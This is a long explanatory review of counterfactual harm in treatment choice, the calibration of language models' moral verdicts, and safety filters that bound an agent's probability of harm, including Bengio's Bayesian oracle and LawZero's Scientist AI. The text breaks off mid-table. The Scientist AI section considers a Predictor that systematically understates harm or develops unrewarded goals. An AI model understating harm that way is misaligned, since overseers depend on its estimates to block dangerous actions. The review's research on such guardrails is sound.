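Richens and colleagues applied their penalty to the antipsychotic aripiprazole. They used a published model, fitted to data from randomised trials, that predicts how much a daily dose reduces the severity of symptoms. The harm at a given dose is the average amount by which patients do worse than they would have with no drug, counting patients who do better as zero. The best dose was 19.3 mg a day without a penalty and 17.3 mg with λ = 100. Near the dose with the greatest average effect, giving up 0.2% of that effect halved the harm, and giving up 2% cut it by 90%.

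These results suggest that the last small improvement in average symptoms can require a large increase in harm. But the harm figures come from an assumed causal model, and the trials can't confirm them. The model assumes that each patient's random variation in symptoms is the same at every dose, so it cancels out when the program compares a dose with no drug. If this variation were independent at each dose, the trials would show the same average results but the calculated harm would be higher, so choosing a model means choosing one value within the bounds.

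Richens and colleagues also prove that no score based only on actions and outcomes can reliably avoid needless harm. For any such score, under fairly mild conditions, patients' responses to treatment could change in a way that makes the score favour a more harmful treatment over a less harmful one that is at least as good on average. The theorem depends on their definition of harm, so it won't persuade anyone who rejects that definition.

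### When does a treatment cause harm?

The simple comparison is unreliable when something else would have caused the same injury. Suppose a nurse gives a patient a fatal overdose, and a second nurse would have given it if the first had not. The patient would have died anyway, so on this comparison the first nurse did not harm him.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, define harm through causation instead. In a summary by Richens and colleagues, an action is harmful in simple cases if the person ends up below a default level of wellbeing and would have done better under another action. Harder cases use a formal test of what caused the outcome, which can hold fixed the fact that the second nurse gave no injection, so that the first nurse's overdose counts as a cause of the death. Because of the default level, not every missed improvement counts as harm. If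 a faint scar is the normal result of an operation, a surgeon who leaves one has not harmed the patient, even if a brilliant colleague would have left none.

In *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022), the same team turn this yes-or-no definition into a quantitative one and extend it to uncertain outcomes and groups of people. They argue that simply adding up everyone's expected harm can give inappropriate answers, and draw on decision theory for alternatives.

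Richens and colleagues reply that the causal definition labels some harmless actions as harmful and is too hard to compute for models like the one for aripiprazole. They also offer a more complex version of their own measure for cases where the route from action to outcome matters. In the 60/50 trial, the two definitions agree if the default level lies between recovery and non-recovery. Both then count the patients who do not recover with the drug but would have recovered without it, so the bounds remain 0 to 40%.

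### The case for counting only average outcomes

Dawid and Senn call the counterfactual approach "dangerously misguided". In the example with the men, a machine that counts each harm three times as heavily as each benefit would withhold the drug, because three times 21% is more than 49%. Recoveries would then fall from 49% to 21%, and Dawid and Senn find it hard to see how this could be ethical. The records support a better policy, which is to ask each man whether he wants the drug and treat only those who do. This would raise recoveries to 70%.

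Sarvet and Stensrud (2023) add in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine* that, except in extreme cases, patients never learn whether a treatment harmed them in this sense, so nobody can check directly whether a policy of avoiding such harm has worked. They define "interventionist" harm as giving a patient a treatment with a worse expected result than the alternative, given what is known about that patient. A trial can measure this kind of harm. Under this definition, giving the 60/50 drug harms nobody if nothing else distinguishes the patients.

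Defenders can answer that a death the doctor causes is worse than one she fails to prevent, so fewer recoveries may be acceptable. But the patients may disagree. Suppose recovery depends partly on luck, so that every patient has a 60% chance of recovering with the drug and a 50% chance without it, and the two outcomes are independent. The drug then "harms" 20% of patients (0.5 × 0.4), so a machine with λ = 1 would withhold it, although it improves everyone's chances.

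Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024), in *Russian roulette*, make a similar point with two revolvers, one with a 1 in 6 chance of killing and the other with a 1 in 7 chance. If a life saved by choosing the safer gun counts half as much as a life saved by choosing the more dangerous one, the more dangerous gun gets the better penalised score. Gelman and Mikhaeil suggest comparing each person's chances under the two options instead of single outcomes. By that comparison, the 60/50 drug harms nobody if it raises everyone's chance of recovery.

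In *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) reply that the same preference can be reasonable elsewhere. Suppose 86% of arrested people would avoid rearrest if a judge required cash bail and 83% if she released them without it. If the two outcomes are independent, bail would prevent a rearrest for 14% of people and cause one for 12%. The judge might still choose release because she gives more weight to harm caused by the state. This is plausible, but bail is itself a burden, and an ordinary score could count that burden against bail without using counterfactuals.

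Their main result is that penalising counterfactual harm satisfies the standard conditions for consistent preferences if those preferences cover everything that could have happened to a person, not just what did happen. They also argue that Gelman and Mikhaeil's remedy is ambiguous and removes the extra weight on harm that it was meant to preserve.

Another charge is that avoiding counterfactual harm leads in circles. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, give a hypothetical example with three options for latent tuberculosis, an infection that isn't yet causing illness. They rank the outcomes from 1 (death) to 6 (cure without side effects):

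| Option | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| No treatment | one sixth die (1), five sixths stay latent (4) |
| Strong antibiotics | half develop highly resistant tuberculosis (2), half are cured with side effects (5) |
| Weak antibiotics | five sixths develop less resistant tuberculosis (3), one sixth are cured without side effects (6) |

Strong antibiotics give at least half of patients a better outcome than no treatment, and weak antibiotics give at least half a better outcome than strong ones. Yet at least two thirds of patients would do better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics. A machine that switched treatments whenever the change helped at least as many patients as it harmed could therefore cycle through the three options forever. Every option has an average outcome rank of 3.5, so a machine that scored outcomes by rank would rate all three equally.

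The circle disappears if the machine measures every option against the same default, because each option then has a single harm score. Koch and colleagues similarly attribute the problem to preferences that depend on which options are available.

None of these replies establishes how many patients the drug harms. Koch and Imai (2025), in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, study the counterfactual scores whose averages a trial can measure. These scores treat the possible outcomes separately and add up the results. When there are only two options, every such score ranks policies the same way as some ordinary score. A machine deciding whether to give the 60/50 drug therefore has to rely on the bounds to give harm extra weight. With three or more options, a measurable counterfactual score can lead to decisions that no ordinary score would.

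### Limits on harm and the choice of default

Some recent methods aim for the best average result while keeping harm low. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts a penalty for the harm rate, while *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions* (2026) maximises benefit subject to a limit on harm. If a hospital sets the limit at 5% and applies it to the upper bound on harm, it can't give the 60/50 drug to everyone, since that could harm up to 40% of patients. It can still give the drug to patients with the marker, since that harms at most 2.5% of all patients.

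The hospital also has to choose the default. *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions* stresses that harm is always relative to a reference policy, and hospitals change their standard care. With no treatment as the default and λ = 1, a cautious machine would not start the 60/50 drug because it might harm 40% of patients. Once the drug is standard care, stopping it harms everyone who recovers only with it, which is between 10% and 50% of patients. Stopping then has a negative net value anywhere within the bounds, so the same machine would continue the drug, even though the evidence and the weight on harm have not changed.

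## Language models as moral judges: measuring calibration

The bounds on the 60/50 drug come from counting patients, but a language model can estimate harm without such a count. If someone asks it whether a nurse may lie to a dying patient, or how likely a dose is to injure a patient, it gives a verdict and, on request, a percentage. A machine could use that percentage directly in a harm estimate, but this is only safe if such percentages are calibrated, meaning that they match how often the events happen.

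### Three ways to get a confidence

A language model writes one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word), and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. When the answer has to be yes or no, a program can read a confidence from these probabilities. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives the formula:

confidence in "yes" = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

P(yes) is the total probability of all the tokens that mean yes, such as "Yes" and "YES". If their probabilities add up to 0.72 and those of the tokens for no add up to 0.08, the confidence is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.08), or 90%. The remaining 0.20 belongs to other words and is not counted.

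The second way is to ask the model for a percentage. The third is to ask the same question many times and count the answers, so that nine yeses out of ten give a confidence of 90%.

If the model answers immediately, repeated answers are random draws from the token probabilities. Five draws can show 80% or 100% agreement but nothing in between, so counting them only gives a noisier estimate than the first method. Repetition adds information when the model reasons before answering, or when the wording of the question changes between runs.

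A stated percentage can differ from both because it is just more generated text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model learns how people express confidence, not how often they are right when they express it. Stated percentages are still sometimes closer to the observed rates than token probabilities are. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) compares them on 490 choices between two answers. The stated percentages missed the observed rates by 12 percentage points on average. The token probabilities missed by 27, because most of them were above 80% or below 20%.

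### Measuring calibration

Suppose a model has rated 1,000 proposed actions, and people later recorded which ones did harm (the figures are invented).

| Model's estimate | Actions | Harmful | Observed rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 800 | 32 | 4% | 3 points |
| 10% | 100 | 15 | 15% | 5 points |
| 50% | 60 | 27 | 45% | 5 points |
| 90% | 40 | 30 | 75% | 15 points |

A reliability diagram plots the observed rate against the estimate, so a perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Here the first two points lie above the diagonal and the last two lie below it.

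The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap, weighted by the number of cases in each row:

ECE = Σ (cases in row / all cases) × |observed rate − estimate|

The ECE for this table is 3.8 points, or 0.038. A low ECE doesn't make a model useful, because a constant guess can be perfectly calibrated, as *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out. A model that gave every action the overall rate of 10.4% would have an ECE of zero but wouldn't distinguish dangerous actions from safe ones.

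The Brier score also takes this into account. It is the average squared difference between the estimate *p* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 if harm occurred and 0 if not:

Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ (*p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²

A lower Brier score is better. The model in the table scores 0.068, and the constant guess scores 0.093. If the true chance of harm is *q*, the expected score of an estimate *p* is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), which is lowest when *p* equals *q*. This is why *ConfidenceBench* (2026) uses the Brier score to reward honest probabilities.

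A machine allowed to take any action with an estimated chance of harm below 2% would take all 800 actions in the first row. Its designers would expect eight of them to do harm, but 32 would. If each action brings a benefit of 2 units and each harm a loss of 100, the break-even chance of harm is 2%. The designers would then expect a net gain of 800 units but get a net loss of 1,600.

Neither summary score gives much warning of this. The gap in the first row is the smallest in the table, and correcting all four rows would improve the Brier score only from 0.068 to 0.066. A designer who uses a threshold therefore has to check the observed rate just below it, which takes many cases. If the true rate is 4%, a test of 100 actions still has a 9% chance of turning up no more than one harmful action. (A score can also be calibrated overall but not within groups, as some reoffending scores show.)

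Some systems do use thresholds this low. *Early Risk Stratification of Dosing Errors in Clinical Trials Using Machine Learning* (2026) classes a predicted risk of dosing errors as low if it is under 2%, but only after correcting the model's raw probabilities.

### What counts as the right answer?

Filling in the table requires a record of whether harm occurred. No such record exists for a verdict such as "this lie is acceptable", so researchers usually compare the model's verdicts with people's. If 60% of a large population would call the lie acceptable, how often "acceptable" counts as correct depends on whose answers the model is scored against.

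| Answer key | Chance that the key reads "acceptable" |
|---|---|
| One person picked at random | 60% |
| Majority of 3 people | 65% |
| Majority of 25 people | 85% |
| Majority of 101 people | 98% |

If 60% of people consider a lie acceptable, a model that answers "acceptable, 60%" is calibrated for predicting the verdict of one random person, but badly underconfident for predicting the majority verdict of 101 people. Neither probability is the chance that the lie really is acceptable. Most people once accepted child labour, and a model calibrated on their verdicts would have given a high probability that it was acceptable.

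A 60–40 split among people also differs from a 60% chance of being right, just as the share of a town that condemns all theft isn't the probability that theft is always wrong.

Researchers who use moral test sets are often careful about how they treat the labels. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026), for example, uses the labels in ETHICS, a widely used collection of moral questions, as benchmark answers but not as objective moral truth.

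People disagree far more about what is right than about what is good for someone. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), three people labelled the same 100 dilemmas. Their agreement, measured by kappa (0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.92 on which option was best for the person described, but only 0.32 to 0.36 on which decision to take.

Kim (2026), in *The Curve Was Stable. The Judgment Was Not*, reports even weaker agreement. Three trained raters decided whether each of 1,500 answers from language models had stopped engaging with the moral conflict in the question. Pairs of raters agreed about 57% of the time, with a kappa of 0.04 to 0.05. Kim warns that such disagreement might come from differing values, but also from vague criteria or ordinary mistakes. Whatever the cause, labels this inconsistent can't be used to test calibration to within a few percentage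 points.

Later outcomes are a firmer standard, but they can test only the factual part of a harm estimate. If a model gives patients a 10% chance of being distressed by the truth, doctors can count how many are distressed, but that count doesn't show whether avoiding the distress would justify a lie.

### Delphi and MoralChoice

Delphi, first released in 2021, is an early language model built to give moral verdicts. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), its developers trained it on 1.75 million human judgements, mostly from educated crowd workers in the United States. Its verdict "it's wrong" therefore predicts what such workers would write, although users are likely to read it as advice.

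Scherrer and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, measured uncertainty in 28 models' moral verdicts. They wrote a set of clear and ambiguous dilemmas, called MoralChoice. To keep phrasing from determining the result, they varied the question wording and option order, and measured how often each model chose each action across all versions.

Most models agreed with common sense on the clear cases and were uncertain on the ambiguous ones. However, most models from OpenAI and Anthropic were highly confident on both.

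### Calibration on moral test questions

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six small and medium-sized open models on seven sets of about 200 items each, roughly half of them harmful. One set came from ETHICS and described everyday actions, which the models had to flag as immoral or let pass. The ECE below is calculated from token probabilities.

| Model | Moral actions flagged | Immoral actions missed | ECE |
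|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 9% | 9% | 0.090 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 25% | 6% | 0.166 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 3% | 79% | 0.184 |
| Mistral-7B | 43% | 6% | 0.215 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12% | 47% | 0.263 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 0% | 0.470 |

Llama flagged every action, so it was right about half the time, and its ECE of 0.47 means it was usually close to certain. OLMo missed four in five immoral actions but has a lower ECE than Mistral because it was less confident in its mistakes. These ECEs are probably a little too high, since small samples tend to inflate ECE.

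The verdicts also depended on which letters Hu assigned to "flag" and "do not flag". When Hu swapped the letters, the share of moral actions that OLMo flagged rose from 3% to 73%. Confidence that changes this much with the lettering can hardly measure how wrong an action is.

All six models were overconfident across the seven sets. For each model, stated confidence had a lower expected calibration error than token probabilities (0.189 against 0.368 for Llama). But token probabilities were better at identifying wrong answers, and agreement over five repeated answers was generally the worst. If people review the half of the items with the lowest token confidence, the error rate on the other half is 4.4% for Qwen2.5-32B, down from 13.6% on the full set. For OLMo, it falls only from 32% to 25%.

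Larger commercial models are harder to test in this way. Hu could not calculate the ECE of GPT-5.4-mini's token probabilities because OpenAI does not release them. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) is a preregistered study of commercially available models, though it is not specifically about morality. The models were overconfident on average, most of all on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones.

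### Confidence where people disagree

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested 22 models on 20 ambiguous dilemmas based on MoralChoice, such as whether to kill a gang leader to free hostages. They asked each model about each dilemma 60 times, surveyed 132 people, and compared the shares of model and human answers that favoured breaking the moral rule.

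| Model | Average distance from the human share |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.24 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.41 |

A program that always answered 50% would have an average distance of at most 0.32 from the human share. The human share was between 30% and 70% on 12 of the 20 dilemmas, so the program would be off by at most 0.2 on those and at most 0.5 on the other eight. Eleven of the 22 models, including GPT-5.1, had average distances above 0.32.

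Sauter and Schirmer also report cross-entropy, which heavily penalizes near-certainty about an answer that many people reject. Lower scores are better. Assuming the usual natural logarithms, a model that always answered 50% would score 0.69, and all 22 models did worse than that. The old Llama-2-7B-Chat did best at 0.74, while GPT-5.1 scored 3.4. But Llama-2's lower confidence seems to have been noise, because its answers matched the direction of human opinion on only 30% of the dilemmas.

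Each human share is a rough estimate based on only about 33 answers. More fundamentally, divided opinion needn't make a careful judge unsure. A model with good reasons for its verdict could be right to favour it 60 times out of 60. The comparison shows that these models don't reproduce human disagreement, but their confidence could still be justified.

Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, found a similar pattern with more data. They used 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, each with about 32 human verdicts, and collected the same number of verdicts from every model. The share of "acceptable" verdicts from the best single models differed from the human share by 25 percentage points on average. Where people were almost evenly split, the gap for GPT models rose to about 34 points, often because the model kept returning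 "acceptable".

Chance explains some of this 34-point gap but leaves most of it unexplained. Two samples of 32 from the same evenly split population would differ by about 10 points on average, so even a perfect imitator would show a gap.

Pooling several models reduced the overall gap slightly, to 22 points. It may not help much more, because models tend to make similar judgments. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), pairs of leading models gave the same moral label 91% of the time, compared with 88% for people. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) adds that a unanimous panel gets the same agreement score whether it is right or wrong.

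A model's decisiveness also depends on the answers it is allowed to give. The studies by Hu, Russo and Sauter and their colleagues pushed models to choose a side. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) let six models pass Moral Machine dilemmas to someone else, and the models did so in 68% to 100% of cases. A designer who sees only forced choices may conclude that a model is fully confident, even though it would have handed over the decision if the prompt had allowed it.

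### Forecasts that outcomes can check

Language models do better on some factual questions that bear on harm. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), which is unrelated to the moral model, used a panel of simulated experts to estimate how often AI agents succeed at cybersecurity tasks. The estimates had an ECE of 1.6 to 4.1 percentage points. The panel had already seen how other agents performed on the same tests, which made this easier than forecasting a new kind of attack. The panel also gave a plausible range with each estimate, but the paper warns against treating these ranges as calibrated confidence intervals.

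*FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) compared four AI agents' forecasts of all 104 matches, made before the matches took place so that the agents couldn't have learned the results in training. The agents made much the same predictions but differed sharply in calibration.

According to *CURA* (2026), the vast majority of studies that use clinical language models to predict risk mainly measure how well the models separate high-risk from low-risk patients, and give little attention to calibration. Good separation is enough to decide whom to examine first, but estimating harm also requires calibrated probabilities, because the estimate multiplies the probability of a harm by its severity.

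A model can also fail to convey the uncertainty around an accurate probability when it puts that probability into words. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) tested how well models describe given risks in ordinary language. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for conveying how likely an event was, but no model scored above 0.40 for conveying how uncertain the estimate was. A doctor who reads such a description may learn the best estimate but not that the range around it is wide.

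### Recalibration

Developers can correct a model's probabilities using cases with known answers. The simplest method, temperature scaling, divides the logarithm of the odds by a single number *T*:

log(new odds) = log(old odds) / *T*

Hu fitted *T* on half the items and tested it on the other half. The best values ranged from 2.7 for OLMo to 9.0 for Llama. With *T* = 9, a confidence of 99.9% becomes 68%. The correction reduced every model's ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6, although Llama's was still 0.118.

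Temperature scaling never moves a probability across 50%, so it doesn't change any verdict. After the correction, Llama still flags every moral action, but with less confidence. A single value of *T* also can't fix the pattern Michael and colleagues found, because it lowers confidence on both the hard questions and the easy ones, where the models were already underconfident.

A correction can also stop working when the cases change, even if the model stays the same. Suppose a model's 1% estimates are accurate at a company where 2% of proposed actions are harmful. A second company uses the same model, but 8% of its proposed actions are harmful. If harmful and harmless actions look the same at both companies, the odds of harm behind each estimate rise by the same factor:

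(0.08/0.92) / (0.02/0.98) = 4.3

At the second company, actions rated at 1% do harm about 4% of the time, so the 2% threshold that was safe at the first company lets them all through. Hu's corrections have the same problem because they come from test sets where about half of the items are harmful. If only 2% of real posts were harmful, a flag with a corrected confidence of 90% would be right about 16% of the time.

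*Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles* (2026) tested a system that combines a language model with a conventional statistical model to estimate the risk of appendicitis in children. It fitted the relation between raw scores and actual cases separately for Regensburg and Düsseldorf. If the intercept and slope reported for each city come from a single logistic fit, the same raw score corresponds to very different risks in the two cities.

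| Raw score | Actual risk in Regensburg | Actual risk in Düsseldorf |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 23% |
| 50% | 5% | 49% |
| 90% | 38% | 74% |

A Düsseldorf hospital that used the Regensburg correction would reduce a child's score from 50% to 5%, although about half of such children there had appendicitis. The raw score would have been more accurate. A hospital can avoid this by refitting the correction on its own patients, but it has to use the system cautiously until it has enough patients with known outcomes. Many methods that offer a statistical guarantee on error rates also assume that new cases resemble the old ones.

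### A classifier that abstains

Since a model's calibration can fail without warning, a machine could test it before relying on its estimates. Hughes and Nguyen (2026), in *The Hard Part Is ∆*, propose such a design in a paper for a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. It deals with conflicts between values, as when a doctor's assistant has to choose between a blunt prognosis and a gentler one. The procedure is:

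1. Estimate how well each possible answer serves each value, such as truth or "grace" (considerate delivery), with an interval around every estimate.
2. Record a conflict if improving one value by a set amount means worsening another by a set amount, even at the low ends of the intervals for the gain and the loss.
3. Abstain from classifying the conflict if the intervals overlap too much, or if the estimates fail a calibration check on separate test questions. The case then goes to a cautious, full review by the system's rules.
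4. Otherwise, decide whether the conflict comes from poor measurement or from the values themselves.

In the last step, Hughes and Nguyen ask whether better measurement would remove the conflict. The system repeats the analysis with better evidence, then with narrower intervals, and then tests whether its scores track the values they stand for. If the conflict disappears, engineers should fix the measurement. If it remains, a moral rule written in advance should settle it. The classifier treats uncertain cases as moral conflicts, so that a technical adjustment doesn't settle a moral dispute without anyone noticing.

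This helps separate factual from moral uncertainty. In the nursing home, better records might show that walking the resident to the toilet is nearly safe, which would remove the conflict between her safety and her dignity. If they showed a substantial risk, someone would still have to weigh the risk of a fall against her humiliation.

The check with narrower intervals has a flaw. Suppose the system records a conflict only if a walk adds at least 0.2 units of harm, and the interval for that added harm runs from 0.25 to 0.6. Any narrower interval inside that one also starts above 0.2. The conflict will therefore remain unless evidence moves the interval, even if the original measurement was poor.

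The calibration check also raises again the problem of deciding which answers are correct. Engineers can compare a predicted risk of falling with recorded falls, but to check a score for "grace" they would need people's ratings. If the raters agree as little as Kim's did, the check will either fail almost every time or pass for no good reason.

For conflicts that remain, the system rescales each moral theory's scores to run from 0 to 1, then weights them by the credence in that theory. Hughes and Nguyen say that changing the credences in two theories from 90% and 10% to 70% and 30% can reverse the choice between the blunt answer and the gentle one. But with only two answers, this rescaling gives a 1 to the answer that a theory ranks higher and a 0 to the other. If the theories disagree, each answer's total equals the credence in the theory that favours it, so the choice can't change until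 the credences cross 50%. The reversal requires a different scale, such as one that reflects how much the choice matters under each theory.

Hughes and Nguyen describe a small test suite, with five kinds of prompt, that checks whether a system follows their procedure, but they report no results from it or from any other trial on data. They leave comparison with people's moral judgements to future work. The classifier's abstention rate would be the first thing to measure, because if the classifier hands over moral dilemmas as readily as the models in *Act or Escalate?* did, nearly all of them will go to the full review.

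## Safety filters that act on an upper bound for the probability of harm

Even a well-calibrated model can be badly wrong about a particular action. Instead of relying on one model, a machine could keep many theories of how the world works and refuse any action whose probability of harm is too high under even one plausible theory. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a filter of this kind. An agent (a program that pursues a goal) suggests actions, and the filter decides which ones the agent may take.

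The theories are like a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, though nobody knows who. A majority vote fails if the right member is in the minority. The committee's highest estimate of the probability of harm is always a safe upper limit, but using it gives a far-fetched theory as much weight as any other. The filter's bound therefore also depends on how well each theory fits the evidence.

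### From many theories to one cautious number

The filter gives each theory τ a prior probability and updates it with every observation *z*:

P(τ | data) ∝ P(τ) × Π P_τ(*z*)

A theory's posterior (its probability given the data) is proportional to its prior multiplied by the probability of all the observed data under that theory. Suppose a care robot is about to walk a resident down a newly polished corridor, and four theories remain (the figures are invented).

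| Theory | Posterior | Chance of a fall |
|---|---|---|
| The floor grips well | 60% | 0.1% |
| It is slightly slippery | 30% | 0.5% |
| It is slippery | 8% | 4% |
| It is like ice | 2% | 30% |

Weighting each chance by its posterior gives an average of 1.13%, so a filter that compared this average with a 2% threshold would allow the walk. Bengio and colleagues study two rules that are more cautious.

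The first, which I call the product rule, multiplies each theory's posterior by the chance of harm it predicts and adopts the theory with the highest product. Here that is the ice theory, so the filter uses that theory's 30% chance of harm and blocks the walk.

The other, the shortlist rule, ranks the theories from highest to lowest posterior probability. It keeps each theory whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. The filter then uses the highest probability of harm that any theory on the shortlist gives, so it applies the worst-case rule only to theories with enough support.

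| α | Theories on the shortlist | Chance of harm used | Decision at a 2% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | the first | 0.1% | allow |
| 0.1 | the first two | 0.5% | allow |
| 0.05 | the first three | 4% | block |
| 0.01 | all four | 30% | block |

When α is 0.1 or higher, the shortlist rule is less cautious than the plain average because it excludes the unlikely theories that contribute most of the expected harm.

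### What the bounds guarantee

The guarantee for the product rule assumes that the observations are independent draws from one unchanging source. The theories must form a list, finite or infinite, and make different predictions, and the true theory τ* must be on the list with a prior above zero. After enough observations:

P(harm | τ*) ≤ P(harm | τ̃)

Here τ̃ is the theory that the product rule selects. The proof starts from the fact that, with enough data, τ* has the highest posterior. The product for τ̃ is at least as high as the product for τ*, and its posterior is no higher, so the probability of harm under τ̃ must be at least as high as under τ*. But the theorem doesn't specify how many observations are enough, so a designer can't use it to determine when the protection begins.

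The guarantee for the shortlist rule doesn't need independent observations, which suits an agent whose own actions change what it sees next. With probability at least 1 − δ, at every moment and for every action:

P(harm | τ*) ≤ the highest P(harm | τ) on the shortlist, if α < δ × P(τ*)

P(τ*) is the true theory's prior. The bound holds because the true theory's posterior has at most a δ chance of ever falling below δ times that prior. Bengio and colleagues explain this with the example of a share that nobody can expect to profit from trading. Its price has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever rising twentyfold, since otherwise buying the share and waiting for that rise would make money on average.

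The condition on α is strict. If the true theory is one of 1,000 with equal priors and the designer wants 95% confidence, α must be below 0.00005, so the filter has to take into account every theory with a posterior of 0.005% or more. A simpler version of the bound avoids the shortlist by dividing the highest product by δ × P(τ*). In the corridor example, with the same prior, this gives an upper bound of 12,000% on the chance of a fall, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 100%.

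### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the filters on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has ten yes-or-no features, and a hidden list determines which features pay. An arm's average reward is the number of paying features it has, and each reward includes random noise. The agent knows each arm's features but not the list, so it starts with 1,024 equally likely theories about which features pay. It favours arms it expects to pay well.

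If a reward exceeds a set limit, the machine explodes and the game ends. The limit roughly equals the average reward of the best arm in a typical game. An arm with exactly that average causes an explosion half the time, so profit and safety conflict. A game also ends after 25 turns or if the filter rejects every arm. The results cover 10,000 games at each of several thresholds.

| Filter | Result |
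|---|---|
| Knows the true theory | almost no deaths at low thresholds, many at 10% |
| Posterior average | no deaths at low thresholds, frequent deaths at higher ones |
| Shortlist, α near 1 | rarely rejects an arm, frequent deaths |
| Shortlist, α near 0 | rejects almost every arm, few deaths and little reward |
| Product rule | about as cautious as the shortlist with α near 0 |

Even perfect knowledge doesn't help at a threshold of 10%, because an agent that takes 25 actions, each with a 10% risk of death, has a 93% chance of dying at least once. At intermediate values of α, the shortlist rule performed much like the plain average, sometimes with more deaths and sometimes fewer.

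Bengio and colleagues don't report how many safe arms each filter blocked, but the low rewards show that filtering greatly reduced performance. The most cautious filters rejected almost every arm, even at the higher thresholds, because they tended to overestimate the harm.

A separate test measured how often the shortlist rule's estimate was at least as high as the true probability of harm. This happened more often than the theoretical guarantee requires, but in this game there is no guarantee once α is above about 0.001. For large α, the rule usually underestimated the danger of arms with a 50% chance of exploding. Its overestimates came from safer arms, so the overall results looked good even though the rule usually failed on the actions that the filter most needed to stop.

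### Scientist AI

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit organisation in Montreal, in June 2025 to build such a guardrail for other AI systems. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that it started with $40 million from philanthropic backers. LawZero's design, Scientist AI, centres on a Predictor that estimates the probability that a statement is true. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the safety argument.

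The training data separate facts from claims. For example, a tobacco company's statement that smoking is harmless is recorded as something the company wrote, and the Predictor has to infer whether it is true. Training also never rewards the Predictor for the effects of its answers. Both choices are meant to stop it from acquiring goals of its own.

Before the system releases an answer, it asks the Predictor for the chance of harm if it does so, *p*₁, and if it stays silent, *p*₀. It withholds the answer if:

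log(*p*₁ / (1 − *p*₁)) − log(*p*₀ / (1 − *p*₀)) > threshold

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor assigns a 55% probability that they would, but it also assigns a 30% probability that releasing the 55% figure would lead to harm, so the user gets no answer.

If the chance of harm without an answer were 1%, the difference in this formula would be 3.7. An answer that raised the chance from 1 in a million to 42 in a million would score the same, although it would add far less expected harm. One that raised it from 50% to 60% would score only 0.4. A single threshold on this scale therefore doesn't limit how much expected harm an answer can add.

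Unlike the rules in the 2024 paper, the 2026 guardrail relies on the Predictor's own estimate, which approximates the average over theories, and allows a margin for error. In the corridor it would start from 1.13% instead of 30%. This should block fewer harmless actions, but the guarantee is relative to what the data support, not to the true theory. An honest Predictor can therefore miss a hazard that the data don't reveal.

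The main theorem of the 2026 paper deals with a different danger, a Predictor that systematically understates harm:

probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among those with similar training error, before training makes any of them more likely. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

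Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many false estimates that fit together. They compare only Predictors with similar error, because training finds accurate Predictors even though these are also extremely rare among random ones. They expect C to be small because nothing in training rewards harmful consequences. They argue that even a system that developed goals nobody rewarded would need the same rare pattern of errors, which training could favour only by accident.

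The argument is reasonable, but the theorem assumes a limit on C, and the paper specifies what sorting facts from claims must achieve without providing a finished algorithm. LawZero acknowledges that its assumptions would benefit from empirical stress-testing.

In September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany for computing equipment, research staff and an office in Berlin. According to the announcement, Scientist AI is in development and "is expected to provide guardrails for today's frontier models".

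### Limiting average loss without a theory

A filter can also have a guarantee that uses no theory of the world at all. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, start with any model whose caution a designer can adjust, such as a filter that blocks actions above some risk score. The designer collects *n* past cases with known outcomes and picks the least strict setting for which:

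(*nR* + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ *a*

*R* is the average loss that the setting would have allowed in those *n* cases, *a* is the limit, and every loss lies between 0 and 1. The added 1 counts the next case as a maximum loss. If the next case comes from the same source as the others, each of the *n* + 1 cases is equally likely to be the last. The expected loss is then the average over all *n* + 1 cases, and the rule keeps that average at or below *a*.

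Suppose the loss is 1 when the filter lets a harmful action through and 0 otherwise, and the limit is 1%.

| Past cases | Harmful actions the setting may let through |
|---|---|
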